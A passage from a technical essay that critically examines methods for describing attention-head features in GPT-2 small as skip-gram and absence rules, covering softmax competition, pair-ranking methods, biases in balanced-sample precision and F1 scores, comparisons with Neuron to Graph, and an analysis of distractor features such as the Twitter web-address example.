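"A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits" also describes a one-layer model as an ensemble of skip-trigrams plus a table of which token follows which. As a mathematical statement, this is false. Suppose a text consists of "red" or "blue", then "up" or "down", then "so". The next word is "yes" after "red up so" or "blue down so", and "no" otherwise. Skip-trigrams give each earlier word a fixed number of points towards "yes" and add them up, but no choice of points gives the right answer in all four cases. The points for red and up must total more than some threshold, and so must the points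 for blue and down, so all four numbers must add up to more than twice the threshold. But the points for red and down must total less than the threshold, and so must the points for blue and up, so the same four numbers must also add up to less than twice the threshold.

Two attention heads can solve the task. If "blue" is present, the first head attends almost entirely to it and copies nothing useful. Otherwise, the head attends to the second word and promotes "yes" for "up" and "no" for "down". The second head treats "red" the same way and makes the opposite predictions. The softmax makes this possible, because attending more to one word means attending less to others. Elhage and colleagues mention in a footnote that attention depends on every earlier token, but do not develop the point.

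These can still be described as skip-trigrams that compete for attention, with strong ones able to block weak ones. But the table entry for "up" then does not determine by itself what "up" does, because that also depends on whether "blue" is present. How much the entry matters in practice depends on how often the two words occur together, which is a property of the text rather than the weights.

Absence rules include this concession in the notation, so "[up] … [so], unless [blue] came earlier" describes the first head correctly. But the objection applies in full to the descriptions that Friedman and colleagues extract automatically, because these consist of skip-gram rules joined with "or". Adding words to a text can never make such a description false once it is true, but it can easily turn off a real feature.

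### Choosing among 600 million pairs

With 24,576 input features, each head has about 604 million possible pairs of query and key features. For a given output feature, Friedman and colleagues first keep the 100 key features with the highest value scores. For each of these, they then keep the 100 query features with the highest attention scores. This leaves 10,000 pairs, or about one in 60,000.

The first step excludes distractors because their value scores are low or negative, so absence rules need a separate search. This search starts from a feature's best skip-gram pair and looks for a key with a higher attention score and a negative value score.

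Friedman and colleagues rank the 10,000 candidates in two ways. The first simply multiplies the weights, $A(q,k) \times V(k)$, and sorts the products. This requires no text, but there are good reasons to distrust it. *Decomposing the QK circuit with Bilinear Sparse Dictionary Learning* explains two problems with picking the largest entries in a table of feature pairs:

- The entries assume that each feature is active with strength 1. An attention score of 0.13 would by itself increase the attention to a position by only about 14% relative to the others. If both features typically have activation 5, the pair adds 3.3 to the score, which multiplies the attention by 27.
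- Two features may never occur in the same text in the right order. The model has no reason to keep such features apart and may even pack their directions close together to save space, which would give a meaningless pair a high score.

A third problem is that Friedman and colleagues fix a key and select the queries with the highest scores, although Elhage and colleagues remark that QK weights are not comparable between different queries. If a query feature adds the same amount to the score of every key, softmax cancels the addition, so attention depends on how a key's score compares with those of the other keys for the same query. A query feature that has high scores with nearly all keys would therefore rank near the top for many keys without directing attention to any particular one.

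The second ranking uses a gradient. Friedman and colleagues attach a multiplier $m_{q,k}$, initially 1, to each pair's attention score. They then measure how fast the output feature's activation changes as the multiplier changes, averaged over a small training set. By the usual rule for differentiating softmax, the gradient for an active feature is

$$\frac{\partial g}{\partial m_{q,k}} = A(q,k)\, f_q(x_t) \sum_{i \le t} f_k(x_i)\, a_{t,i}\,(v_i - \bar v)$$

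where $g$ is the activation, $v_i$ is the total value at position $i$, and $\bar v$ is the attention-weighted average of these values. The gradient deals with all three problems, at least on the training texts. The activations enter directly, a pair that never occurs gets zero, and raising every score equally has no effect.

Gradient ranking also has drawbacks. It can make a pair look unimportant when the pair already receives nearly all the attention, because strengthening it slightly changes almost nothing. If "river" has value 3 and 0.71 of the attention, the factor $a_{t,i}(v_i - \bar v)$ is about 0.62, but with 0.99 of the attention, the factor is only 0.03. Texts where the feature is inactive also contribute nothing, since ReLU has a gradient of zero there. This may partly explain why gradient ranking reached higher coverage with fewer pairs but had lower precision.

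Finally, Friedman and colleagues join the best pairs with "or". The resulting description predicts that the output feature is active if, for at least one pair, the query feature is active at the current position and its partner is active there or at an earlier position.

The study of bilinear dictionaries gives a rough idea of how many feature pairs attention needs. It trained new dictionaries, with 2,400 query features and 2,400 key features per layer, to reproduce the attention patterns in three layers of GPT-2 small. Across 12 heads, this gives about 69 million entries per layer. A learned mask removed more than 99.9% of them, leaving between 25,000 and 51,000 per layer, and the attention patterns stayed largely intact. That percentage makes the result look better than it is, because 80–95% of the features had died during training and removing their entries had no effect. Among the live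 features, the mask removed 80–90% of entries. This still leaves a few thousand pairs per head, far more than anyone would want to read.

### Turning a list of pairs into a sentence

Friedman and colleagues give examples of two features from layer 0, where each input feature corresponds to a token or a position. These are some of their highest-scoring pairs:

| Output feature | Key and its value score | Queries and their attention scores |
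|---|---|---|
| "If … then" | If, 0.139 | then 0.132; Then 0.089; you 0.088 |
| "If … then" | Both, 0.108 | én 0.076; pos69 0.074; pos81 0.073 |
| Vehicle | vehicle, 0.145 | sober 0.141; cruise 0.128 |
| Vehicle | truck, 0.096 | sober 0.118; seat 0.097; Bra 0.097 |

The first list could become the sentence "fires on 'then' when 'If' came earlier". This describes the main behaviour well and uses only one pair. It fits the passages with high activations, such as one about a funeral home in which a sentence begins with "If" and continues after a comma with "then".

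The sentence also omits part of the list. The attention score of "you" with "If" is two thirds that of "then" with "If". Under the "or" rule, including this pair would predict activity on "you" in "If you want to take the risk", well before "then" appears. Readers will probably also assume that "If" and "then" belong to the same conditional sentence, which the list does not specify. An "If" in one sentence and an unrelated "then" three sentences later would satisfy the rule equally well.

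The pairs with "Both" look meaningless. No obvious pattern links "Both" to the word fragment "én", yet the product of their scores is 45% of the product for "If" and "then". The labels "pos69" and "pos81" presumably refer to positions in the text. *Understanding Positional Features in Layer 0 SAEs* examined what appears to be the same input SAE and found about 50 features that respond to position, most of them to a range of neighbouring positions. Friedman and colleagues trained and tested their output features on sequences of 64 tokens, in which a feature centred on position 69 or 81 would rarely or never be active. These pairs illustrate the co-occurrence problem because the weights rank them highly even though they could almost never occur in the test texts.

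The vehicle feature needs a longer description. "Vehicles" is another of its top keys, with "sober", "cruise" and "instrument" as queries. A reasonable description might be "fires on words to do with driving, such as 'cruise' or 'seat', after a word for a vehicle". This goes well beyond the evidence of a few tokens, since "a word for a vehicle" includes vans and motorcycles, and "words to do with driving" includes hundreds of words. The generalisation may well be right. The feature also activates on a passage about Tesla owners and Autopilot and another about a sports sedan, and neither excerpt contains "vehicle", "vehicles" or "truck". But the person who wrote the description supplied the category, and the description's precision and coverage could differ a lot from those of the pairs.

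"Sober" is the top query for all three keys, yet most people would leave it out of the sentence. It may belong there because of articles about drunk driving, or it may be a query feature that scores high for many keys, in which case softmax would cancel most of its effect. We can't tell which from the weights in this short list. "Bra" may be the start of a word like "Braking", or it may be noise.

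### Why later layers need labels

At layer 0, translating features into words is fairly safe. The head's input is just the sum of a token embedding and a position embedding, and the tokens that activate an input feature most show what it stands for.

At layer 5, the vector at "river" also contains what earlier layers have written there, perhaps that the river is in France or that the sentence is a question. An input feature at this layer needs its own description before a rule can mention it. In a model without MLPs, Friedman and colleagues suggest that one could substitute the rules of one layer into those of the next, which would produce longer patterns such as "[a] … [b] … [c]". The expanded rules grow very quickly. If a rule refers to two features, and each needs 100 pairs to describe, the expanded rule has 10,000 combinations.

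Errors accumulate as well. Suppose a label correctly describes when its feature is active 90% of the time. If errors are independent, both labels in a two-label rule are right only 81% of the time. If each of those labels depends in turn on two labels from the layer below, with the same error rate, all four lower-layer labels are right 66% of the time.

Friedman and colleagues do not test for this kind of error. They predict whether an output feature is active from whether the chosen input features are active, not from whether a person's description of those features applies. A high score at a later layer would show that the pairs are good predictors, but not that a sentence someone writes from them is also a good predictor.

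The MLPs between attention layers are a further obstacle. Friedman and colleagues say that one can ignore them when tracing features back to tokens, but that the resulting descriptions will be incomplete. The input features still reflect the MLPs, because the input SAE reads the whole residual stream, but the descriptions leave out how tokens activate those features.

Ge and colleagues account for the MLPs by replacing each one with a transcoder, a network similar to an SAE, except that it takes the MLP's input and predicts its output as a sum of a few features. The connection from an earlier feature to a transcoder feature is a fixed number given by the weights, whereas an earlier feature's effect on an ordinary MLP's output changes with the input. One could then continue deriving rules from the weights through the MLPs, although each transcoder introduces an approximation error that no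 rule explains.

### When different features attract attention and carry the value

Friedman and colleagues assume that the key features with high value scores are also the ones that attract attention. They acknowledge that this may be wrong, for example when an output feature fires if the previous word is an adjective. The head would attend to that word because of its position, but what it copies would depend on the word's meaning.

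Ge and colleagues found a real case in GPT-2 small. Their text mentions "WebM" twice, and the tokenizer splits the word into "Web" and "M". On the second "Web", an induction feature activates and makes "M" more likely. Its activation comes largely from features at the first "M" that indicate the token "M" or, more generally, a single capital letter. One of them provides 35% of the activation and seven others provide another 33%. The head attends to the first "M" mainly because of other features. The pairs that contribute most to the attention score link a "Web" feature at the query position to a feature at the first "M" that indicates that the previous token was "Web". An earlier head put that information there.

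The extraction procedure would probably fail on this feature. It first selects keys with high value scores, so it would keep the "M" features and look for queries that match them. It would drop the feature for "the previous token was 'Web'" unless that feature also had a high value score. The gradient could otherwise have identified the "Web" feature, because the formula multiplies a key feature's activation by the total value at its position, whichever feature supplies that value. Starting with more candidates might therefore help.

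This limitation is serious because there are so many induction features. A faithful rule for "WebM" would need a key position where both the token is "M" and the token before it is "Web".

### Position, and several features at once

The attention score is a sum over all pairs of active features, with one feature from each position. If 20 features are active at each position, 400 pairs contribute. A rule keeps one of these pairs, on the assumption that the others do not change the outcome.

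A skip-gram rule, which allows any text between its two tokens, can fail when attention also depends on position. Friedman and colleagues imagine a head in which the words "If" and "then" contribute a positive attention score, but their positions contribute a negative one when the words are far apart. The feature would fire on nearby pairs but not on distant ones, so the rule would be wrong about the distant pairs. Such effects are not rare. Elhage and colleagues found that even one-layer models tend to have a few heads that attend mainly by position, such as one that attends to the current or previous token.

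At layer 0, rules should be able to treat position separately from tokens. The study of the layer-0 SAE found almost no overlap between token features and position features, so each attention score splits neatly into token and position parts. According to the study, this probably does not hold in later layers, where attention has mixed the two kinds of information. Most positional features cover a range of positions, so expressing a condition like "immediately before" late in a text takes a combination of several feature pairs.

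Most newer models use rotary embeddings instead of adding position embeddings. These rotate queries and keys by an angle that depends on position, so the attention score between two features also depends on the distance between their tokens. A table of scores $A(q,k)$ therefore needs an extra dimension for distance.

Two papers from 2026 may help test the assumption that one pair of features is enough. *Singular Vectors of Attention Heads Align with Features* splits a head's QK matrix into independent components, each of which matches one query direction to one key direction. In a toy model with known features, one component accounted for nearly all of the difference in attention when only one relevant feature pair was present. If this holds in real models, the number of components contributing to attention in a given case would indicate whether a rule with a single pair can be adequate.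 This is harder to confirm in real models because their true features are unknown.

*Decomposing Query-Key Feature Interactions Using Contrastive Covariances* (2026) compares queries and keys that match in some property with ones that do not, holding other properties constant, instead of analyzing individual feature pairs. The difference reveals a small set of directions through which the head uses that property. A description could then be "attends to words that match in this property", which may be closer to what the head computes than a long list of matching pairs. But the researcher has to choose the property in advance, whereas extraction from an SAE can find patterns nobody thought to look for.

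### Features that specialise as queries or keys

Liu and Deng used the same attention scores to classify input features by their role in attention. They did this for Gemma 2 2B, Gemma 2 9B and Llama 3.1 8B, using only the models' weights. For every feature in a layer's SAE, they calculated the query and key it would produce in each head of the next layer, and its score with every other feature. They then applied softmax across the whole dictionary, as if each query could attend to all features at once.

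A feature is called a query specialist if, in at least one head, the ten keys it attends to most receive more than 95% of its attention. It is called a key hub if it receives, on average, more than 25% of the attention of the ten queries that attend to it most. Both types appeared at every depth in all three models. The thresholds are arbitrary, but the pattern across layers was similar with much looser ones.

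No real text contains the whole dictionary, so these numbers could have been an artefact of the simulation. To check, Liu and Deng removed features while the model processed the text that activated them most. They compared each removal with removing a non-specialist feature of similar size that was active at the same position. Removing a query specialist changed the relevant head's attention more, by a median factor of 43 to 2,161 depending on the layer and model. For key hubs, the median factor was 9 to 37. The weights therefore identified features that direct attention, but the experiment did not test whether a hub attracts attention from the specific queries the weights predict.

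Liu and Deng also tested whether these features have clear meanings. They counted a feature as semantic if the tokens it promotes or recognises form a tight cluster, such as variants of "freeze" and "cold". In both Gemma models, semantic features had lower attention scores than the others in most layers. In Llama, the same was true of later features that promote output tokens, but early features that recognise input tokens could have higher scores than the rest. The test is narrow because a feature for "inside a quotation" would probably fail it despite having an obvious meaning. Still, the results suggest that in many layers the features with the most influence on attention are the hardest to name with a single word. This makes rules harder to write, since a rule needs names for both its key and its query.

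## Testing rules by predicting activations on held-out text

A list of feature pairs derived from the weights leaves out competition for attention, and each pair leaves out every other feature active at the same two positions. The list may still predict well if these omissions rarely matter. Friedman and colleagues tested this on the attention heads of GPT-2 small. They sampled 100 output features per head, about 14,400 in all, and used each feature's best pairs to predict whether the feature is active at a given position.

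### How the test works

Friedman and colleagues trained the output SAEs on two billion tokens of web text, then recorded the features' activations on 50,000 sequences of 64 tokens from the same data. The procedure that ranks the pairs did not use the test sequences, but the SAEs' training data may have included them.

Given a list $R$ of pairs, the description predicts that the output feature is active at position $t$ exactly when

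$$\text{for some } (q,k) \in R \text{ and some } i \le t: \quad f_q(x_t) > 0,\;\; f_k(x_i) > 0,\;\; A(q,k) > 0,\;\; V(k) > 0$$

Any activation above zero counts, so a weak activation of the "river" feature anywhere earlier in the text has the same effect as a strong one right next to "bank". The conditions on $A$ and $V$ probably exclude very little, because the procedure has already selected for high scores.

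The paper gives two different sample sizes. The main text lists 100 positive and 100 negative examples per feature, split evenly between training and evaluation. The appendix lists 150 of each, split evenly between training, validation and test. The discrepancy should hardly affect the scores, because both versions leave 50 positives and 50 negatives for the final test. But it does change which features qualify, since a feature had to be active in at least 100 of the 50,000 sequences under the first version and at least 150 under the second.

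The positive examples are the sequences with the feature's strongest activations, and the position to predict is the one where the activation peaks. The negative examples are random positions in random sequences where the feature is inactive.

### Better with more pairs, worse in later layers

Coverage rose as Friedman and colleagues added pairs, up to about 1,000 per feature. A description joins its pairs with "or", so a new pair can add predictions of activity but never remove one, and coverage cannot fall. False alarms accumulate in the same way. If each of 100 pairs wrongly predicted activity at a different 0.1% of inactive positions, the description would be wrong at 10% of them.

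The gradient ranking had higher coverage than the weight ranking but lower precision, and some of the gap in precision may come from a scoring convention. Friedman and colleagues set a list's precision to 1 when it predicts no activity. The weight ranking sometimes places pairs high that can hardly ever occur together, such as "Both" with position 69 in a 64-token sequence, and a list of such pairs would get a precision of 1 because it never fires. F1 avoids this problem because it is zero when coverage is zero.

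F1 was generally lower in later layers, which also needed more pairs. The paper plots the average F1 scores on an axis marked from 0.1 to 0.8, so even the best layers score noticeably below 1. Half of the test cases are positive, so a baseline rule that always predicts activity has a coverage of 1, a precision of 0.5 and an F1 of 0.67. A layer with an average F1 of 0.6 scores below this baseline, although its rules may be far more informative.

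Friedman and colleagues suggest that the scores may decline because the input features are not the right units in later layers. Induction features could be another cause, because they can occur only after the first layer and the search for pairs is likely to miss them.

The abstract makes a stronger claim, that around 100 skip-gram rules may describe a majority of features well. This is difficult to check from the curves, because they show averages and the paper sets no threshold for "well". An average F1 of 0.7 could mean that every feature scores 0.7, or that 70% score 1 and the rest 0. The conclusion claims only that relatively simple rules can achieve reasonable quality for some features.

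### How rare features change the score

The balanced test gives much higher precision than ordinary text would. Suppose a rule fires at 95% of the positions where the feature is active and at 5% of those where it is not. The table shows how precision falls in a sample of 10,000 tokens as the feature becomes rarer.

| Share of tokens where the feature is active | Correct predictions | False alarms | Precision | F1 |
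|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% (balanced test) | 4,750 | 250 | 0.95 | 0.95 |
| 10% | 950 | 450 | 0.68 | 0.79 |
| 1% | 95 | 495 | 0.16 | 0.28 |
| 0.1% | 9.5 | 499.5 | 0.02 | 0.04 |

The rule is the same in every row. When the feature is active on 1% of tokens, more than five in six of the rule's predictions of activation are wrong, because there are 99 inactive tokens for every active one. The bottom rows are realistic for many features. In the attention SAEs that Kissane and colleagues trained on GPT-2 small, about 20 features or fewer were active on each token, usually out of 24,576, so the average feature was active on less than 0.1% of tokens.

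To reach a precision of 0.95 at the 1% rate, the rule must fire on no more than about one inactive token in 2,000. Fifty negatives are far too few to measure a rate this low for a single feature. Even if a rule fires on none of the 50, its true false-alarm rate could still be 5%. Averaging over thousands of features makes the mean more reliable, but it doesn't correct the proportions of positives and negatives in the test.

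Oikarinen, Yan and Weng (2025), in *Evaluating Neuron Explanations*, tested whether scoring methods give a lower score to an explanation that is too broad. They took correct explanations and added random inputs until each explanation covered about twice as many inputs as it should. On an ordinary sample of inputs, F1 fell for 99.8% of neurons, and correlation did equally well. But correlation fell for only 60% of neurons when half of the inputs were the most strongly activating ones and half were random.

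They did not try F1 on such a half-and-half sample, but arithmetic suggests it has the same weakness. If a feature is active on 1% of tokens and a rule covers all of these plus an equal number of random others, the rule's true precision is 0.5. But only about 1% of the inactive tokens are false alarms, so a sample of 50 inactive tokens would include one about half the time, and the measured precision would be about 0.99.

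Friedman and colleagues could have avoided the problem with little extra computation. Scoring a free-text label requires a language model to judge every passage, and *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders* (2024) describes measuring precision this way as extremely compute-intensive. A symbolic rule needs only a lookup, so they could have run their rules on all 50,000 sequences, which contain 3.2 million tokens. *A Geometric View for Understanding Concept Learning and Neuron Interpretation* (2026) does something similar. It computes F1 for letter rules such as "starts with b" on the whole test vocabulary, because samples with fixed group sizes favour broad rules.

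### Near misses and weak activations

Random negatives also barely test the part of each rule that depends on earlier tokens. An example is the feature that fires on "then" when "If" came earlier. If one token in a thousand is "then", a set of 50 random negatives will contain no "then" about 95% of the time. The rule "fires on every 'then'" would therefore usually get the same score as the correct rule, even though it leaves out the role of attention. To distinguish the two rules, the test would need negatives in which "then" appears without an "If" before it.

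*Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders* describes a feature that is active at the end of "don't stop" and "can't stop". An explanation that covers every "stop" still gets a high score on a metric that depends mostly on coverage.

The measured coverage is also too favourable, because it is based on only the strongest activations. For a feature that is active in 5,000 of the 50,000 sequences, the 100 strongest make up 2% of the cases a full description would have to explain, and the rest may look quite different. *Binary Sparse Coding for Interpretability* (2025) shows a feature whose top activations all come from computer code, while its weaker ones come from various contexts. That study tests descriptions on activations from every tenth of the range, from weakest to strongest. Friedman and colleagues mention using a wider range of activations as a possible improvement to their own test.

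Finally, yes-or-no scoring ignores how strongly the feature activates. When "savings" weakens the riverbank feature from 2.1 to about 0.7, the skip-gram rule still counts as fully correct. Friedman and colleagues chose this scoring because it is simple and easy to interpret, but they acknowledge that it may lose meaningful information.

### Is a list of 100 pairs still a description?

Describing one output feature with 100 pairs takes up to 200 feature labels. Describing all 2,048 features of each of the 144 heads this way would take about 29 million pairs. Friedman and colleagues say the vehicle feature's longer list is still fairly easy to understand because its terms do not interact. Joining pairs with "or" does help, because a reader can check each pair without thinking about the others, but it is hard to form an idea of what a feature does from 100 separate checks.

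The list of 100 pairs may reduce to a simpler rule. The procedure picks queries separately for each key, so the pairs could be ten keys with the same ten queries each, or "one of these ten words, after one of those ten", which is quite readable. "Sober" appears under all three of the vehicle feature's listed keys, so there is at least some repetition. If the pairs have little in common, though, the list is a poor summary, since it has twice as many entries as the 50 positive training examples the gradient ranking used for each feature.

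How many pairs are worth keeping depends on what they cost in precision. If a description makes $M$ predictions of activity, of which $h$ are right, and the feature is active at $P$ positions, then

$$F_1 = \frac{2h}{P + M}$$

Adding a pair raises F1 only if the fraction of its new predictions that are correct exceeds half the current F1. Suppose F1 is 0.8 and 90% of a pair's new predictions are correct on the balanced test. Adding the pair raises F1, because 90% is well above the 40% threshold. On a test with realistic proportions, where the feature is active on, say, 1% of tokens, only about 8% of the same pair's new predictions would be correct, and adding it would lower F1 unless F1 were below about 0.17. A balanced test therefore favours longer lists. With realistic proportions, the best description might have far fewer than 100 pairs, but it would also have lower coverage.

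### Neuron to Graph, the earlier test

The yes-or-no test follows an older method for MLP neurons, which Foote, Nanda and colleagues (2023), in *Neuron to Graph*, applied to all 18,432 neurons of a six-layer model. The model uses an activation function called SoLU, which tends to make neurons easier to interpret. Neuron to Graph finds its rules by editing text and does not look at weights:

1. It takes a passage that strongly activates the neuron and finds the token where the activation peaks. It removes everything before that token, then adds the preceding tokens back one by one until the activation reaches half its original value.
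2. It replaces each remaining token with padding to see how much the activation falls. Tokens that matter little become wildcards.
3. A small language model, DistilBERT, suggests substitutes for the important tokens. The method keeps those that preserve at least half of the activation.
4. It merges the resulting patterns into a graph, which can predict activations on new text.

One neuron in layer 4 responds to text like "category: reptiles", but its response also depends on "idae" appearing earlier in the text, as in the gecko family "Gekkonidae". This is close to a skip-gram rule, except that each wildcard stands for exactly one token, so the same two words at a different distance need a separate path through the graph.

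Foote and colleagues took the 20 passages that activate each neuron most, built the graph from ten, and tested it on the other ten. They counted a neuron as firing when its activation was above half its maximum. They also tested two baselines. The token lookup ignores context and predicts firing on any token that activated the neuron in the training passages. The five-token lookup also requires the five preceding tokens to match.

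| Layer | Graph precision | Graph coverage | Graph F1 | Token lookup F1 | Five-token lookup F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.67 | 0.84 | 0.68 | 0.53 | 0.17 |
| 1 | 0.64 | 0.82 | 0.65 | 0.44 | 0.18 |
| 2 | 0.56 | 0.75 | 0.55 | 0.37 | 0.17 |
| 3 | 0.45 | 0.71 | 0.45 | 0.30 | 0.18 |
| 4 | 0.39 | 0.66 | 0.38 | 0.28 | 0.18 |
| 5 | 0.38 | 0.68 | 0.37 | 0.27 | 0.28 |

The baselines are at opposite extremes of the trade-off between length and coverage. The five-token lookup had a precision of 0.86 to 0.97 but covered only 13–26% of the firing tokens, while the token lookup covered 78–90% with a precision of at most 0.45. The token lookup also shows how well one can predict activations without any context. The test of attention rules lacks this comparison and needs it even more.

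These scores aren't directly comparable with those of Friedman and colleagues, because Foote and colleagues scored every token in their test passages, about 10,000 per neuron. Most of these are tokens on which the neuron doesn't fire, in passages where it fires elsewhere. If a neuron fires on 1% of the tokens, the layer 0 averages correspond to a false-alarm rate of about 0.4%, and the same graphs would have a precision of about 0.995 on a balanced test with random negatives. An earlier paper by the same group, *N2G* (2023), reported separate scores for firing and non-firing tokens. The scores for non-firing tokens were 0.99 or 1.0 in every layer, which shows that correctly predicting when a neuron won't fire is little evidence of a good rule. However, these tests cover only the passages that activate a neuron most.

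*Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders* later applied an improved version of the method to SAE features in GPT-2 small. It built each graph from up to 16 random activations and measured coverage on 16 others, so the test was not limited to the strongest activations. Results varied widely between features. One graph had a precision of 0.97 and a coverage of 0.56, while another had 0.06 and 0.05. Features in early layers were again easier to describe with token patterns.

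Neuron to Graph's performance probably declines with depth because it matches exact tokens, while later neurons respond to more abstract concepts. This explanation fits the attention rules less well because they refer to the features that the head reads, which may already be abstract at layer 8, for example.

The same study also ran a test that weights precision and coverage by their effect on the model. It used the graphs to predict feature activations at layer 8, rebuilt the residual stream from these predictions and measured how well GPT-2 small could still predict text. Predictions from the graphs preserved more of the model's performance than predictions based only on pairs of neighbouring tokens. Nobody seems to have run this test on rules for attention features, though it would directly show how much the unexplained activity matters.

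### No replication in larger models yet

As of December 2026, nobody appears to have published a replication of the prediction experiment or extended it to a larger model, although Friedman and colleagues released their code. The nearest studies address different questions. Liu and Deng studied models of up to 9 billion parameters but did not test whether pairs predict activity. *Explaining Attention with Program Synthesis* predicts attention patterns in models up to Llama-3B, but only for whole heads.

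A related result suggests that the method may be hard to extend to larger models. *Encoding and Propagation of Grammatical Number in Large Language Models* (2026) used gradients to search for SAE features related to singular and plural. The search failed on Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.1 8B, and the study concludes that larger models will need either much more computation or another low-compute way to find promising features. It searched for features rather than pairs, so ranking pairs by gradient might still work. But larger dictionaries tend to have rarer and more specific features, and *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders* warns that this makes overly broad explanations a more serious problem. A balanced test would therefore be even more misleading for larger dictionaries than it is in GPT-2 small.

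## Testing absence and counting rules by editing the text

Skip-gram rules describe when a feature fires. Finding out what stops it from firing is harder, because a list of activating examples contains only passages in which nothing stopped it.

A feature might fire at the end of web addresses unless the text has mentioned Twitter. Its 20 strongest examples will not include "twitter", but they will also lack thousands of words that have no effect on it. If 2% of web addresses appeared in texts that mention Twitter and the word had no effect, 20 random examples would still all lack it about two thirds of the time. Random inactive text also helps little, because most of it contains no web address. The informative passages are those where a rule predicts activity but the feature stays off, so you need a rule before you can search for them.

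Examples that activate the distractor do not help either. A reader who sees an input feature fire on "twitter" in many passages has no reason to suspect that it weakens another feature several words later. The key hubs that Liu and Deng identified pose the same problem, because a feature can attract attention without corresponding to any recognisable token.

### Finding a distractor in the weights

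Friedman and colleagues therefore look for distractors in the weights. For each output feature, they take the key feature $k$ with the highest value score and the query feature $q$ with the highest attention score for that key. A distractor is any other key feature $k'$ with

$$A(q,k') > A(q,k) \quad\text{and}\quad V(k') < 0$$

Comparing two keys for the same query is sound, but the cut-off at zero is arbitrary. A key with a value score of 0.001 diverts as much attention as one with −0.001, but only the negative one counts as a distractor.

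A bigger concern is that many features could pass this test by chance. Suppose value scores are negative half the time and unrelated to attention scores. If three keys outrank $k$ for the query $q$, at least one of them has a negative value score with probability 7/8. If ten keys outrank it, the probability is 99.9%. With 24,576 input features, $k$ would have to be very near the top of the ranking to avoid a distractor. Shuffling the value scores and repeating the search would give an estimate of how many distractors arise this way, but the paper reports no such comparison.

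### The web-address feature

The paper's main example is a feature of head 0 in the first layer. It fires on "com" when "://" came earlier, as in a passage that ends with the address of a CNBC video page. It does not fire on "com" in a short passage that consists of the word "Retweet" and Twitter's own address. For the query "com", the published scores are:

| Key | Attention score | Value score |
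|---|---|---|
| :// | 0.079 | 0.119 |
| twitter | 0.097 | −0.007 |

The attention scores look almost equal, but softmax magnifies the difference. As an illustration, suppose that all three input features have an activation of 10 and that "com" can attend only to these two keys. The score of "://" is then 10 × 10 × 0.079 = 7.9, and the score of "twitter" is 9.7. The attention that "://" receives is

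$$\frac{e^{7.9}}{e^{7.9}+e^{9.7}} = \frac{1}{1+e^{1.8}} \approx 0.14$$

and "twitter" takes the other 0.86. Without "twitter", "://" would have all the attention and contribute 10 × 0.119 = 1.19 to the output feature. With it, the total is

$$0.14 \times 1.19 - 0.86 \times 0.07 \approx 0.17 - 0.06 = 0.11$$

so the output falls by about nine tenths. Nearly all of the fall comes from diverted attention. If the value score of "twitter" were exactly zero, the output would still fall by 86%.

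The calculation leaves out a lot. Real passages have other tokens, several features are active at each position, and layer normalisation rescales the vectors. GPT-2 also divides attention scores by 8, and the paper's formula for the score does not include this step. The size of the fall depends heavily on such details:

| Assumption | Fall in the output |
|---|---|
| As above | 91% |
| Activations of 5 instead of 10 | 65% |
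| Scores divided by 8 | 59% |
| A first token with value zero attracts as much attention as "twitter" | 65% |

In every version, the feature weakens but its input stays positive. The SAE's encoder would have to subtract a constant, as many encoders do, to switch the feature off completely. With a constant of 0.2, the output in the original calculation would fall from 0.99 to zero.

The scores don't depend on "twitter" being part of the address, so under this rule a mention of "twitter" two sentences earlier should also weaken the feature at the end of a CNBC address. Comparing the two printed passages can't confirm this because they differ in length and in nearly every word. A more convincing test would be to insert "twitter" near the start of the CNBC passage, or to replace "twitter" with another site's name in the Retweet passage.

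### What happens when distractors are added

Friedman and colleagues first measured how often distractors occur naturally. Depending on the layer, 5% to 25% of the examples that matched a feature's top skip-gram pair also contained its distractor. So even if the distractor turned the feature off every time, adding an "unless" clause to the rule would correct at most 5% to 25% of its predictions.

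Examples with the distractor had lower average activations than examples without it. This is only a correlation. Later positions in a passage have more words before them, so they are more likely to follow a distractor, but they also follow more of everything else that competes for attention. The averages were low either way, on a scale that ends at about 0.1. Presumably many passages that match the pair activate the feature weakly or not at all, even without a distractor. If so, distractors explain only part of a rule's false alarms.

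The researchers tested for a causal effect by editing passages. For each distractor feature, they found the token in the vocabulary that activates it most, then inserted copies of that token at the start of passages that contained the skip-gram pair and activated the output feature. They did this only for the first layer, where no earlier layer can change what the inserted tokens contribute.

The average activation fell with each added copy. The paper's text mentions one to four copies, but its plot is marked from zero to three. The plotted averages all lie between roughly 0.3 and 0.475, so the total fall is at most about 40%. Typical distractors therefore seem much weaker than "twitter" in the calculation above, where one copy removes 91%.

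An average can't show how often the feature stops firing. It would fall by the same amount if every feature lost a third of its activation, or if a third of the features stopped firing and the rest did not change. The rule "does not fire at B if C came earlier" is satisfied only when the activation falls to zero, and the number of activations that did so would have been easy to report.

The experiment also needs a control that adds unrelated words, and the paper reports none. In GPT-2, adding a word at the beginning shifts every later word to a new position, and the first layer receives position information directly. Any added word also takes at least a little attention. And since the chosen passages already activated the feature, an arbitrary change is probably more likely to lower its activation than to raise it. If unrelated words lowered the average activation nearly as much, the effect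 would have little to do with distractors. Competition for attention would explain the steady decline with more copies, but shifting the text by one, two or three positions could also have a cumulative effect.

### How common are distractors?

The paper gives three different figures for how many features have a distractor:

- The abstract finds absence rules in "over a fourth of features" in the first layer.
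- The introduction reports at least one distractor for "over a third of skip-gram features", in a sentence about behaviour that appears as early as the first layer.
- The results section finds a distractor for "the majority of skip-gram features", without naming a layer.

These figures probably refer to different groups of features. A plot in the appendix shows that the share of output features with a distractor rises with depth. "Over a fourth" corresponds to the shallow layers. "The majority" presumably describes all layers together, since the results section refers to the appendix for its statistics.

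The basis for the "over a third" figure is less clear. It may also describe the first layer but count only features with a usable skip-gram rule. For example, if 27 of 100 features had distractors and only 75 had a skip-gram rule, the share would be 27% of all features and 36% of those with a rule. This is a guess, because the paper does not give the number of skip-gram features.

The appendix also defines the top pair differently, as the pair with the highest product of attention score and value score. The results section picks the key first and then the best query for it. Suppose one key has a value score of 0.12 but no attention score above 0.05, and another has a value score of 0.10 and an attention score of 0.13. The search in the results section would start from the first key and the search in the appendix would start from the second, so the two searches could give different answers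 about whether the feature has a distractor.

The rise with depth does not necessarily mean that later layers rely more on absence rules. Skip-gram rules also predict less well in later layers. If the top pair is a poorer guess there, more of the keys that the query attends to probably outrank the pair's key, so the search is more likely to find one with a negative value score by chance. The editing experiment covers only the first layer, so it cannot test this explanation.

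### A rule or a side effect

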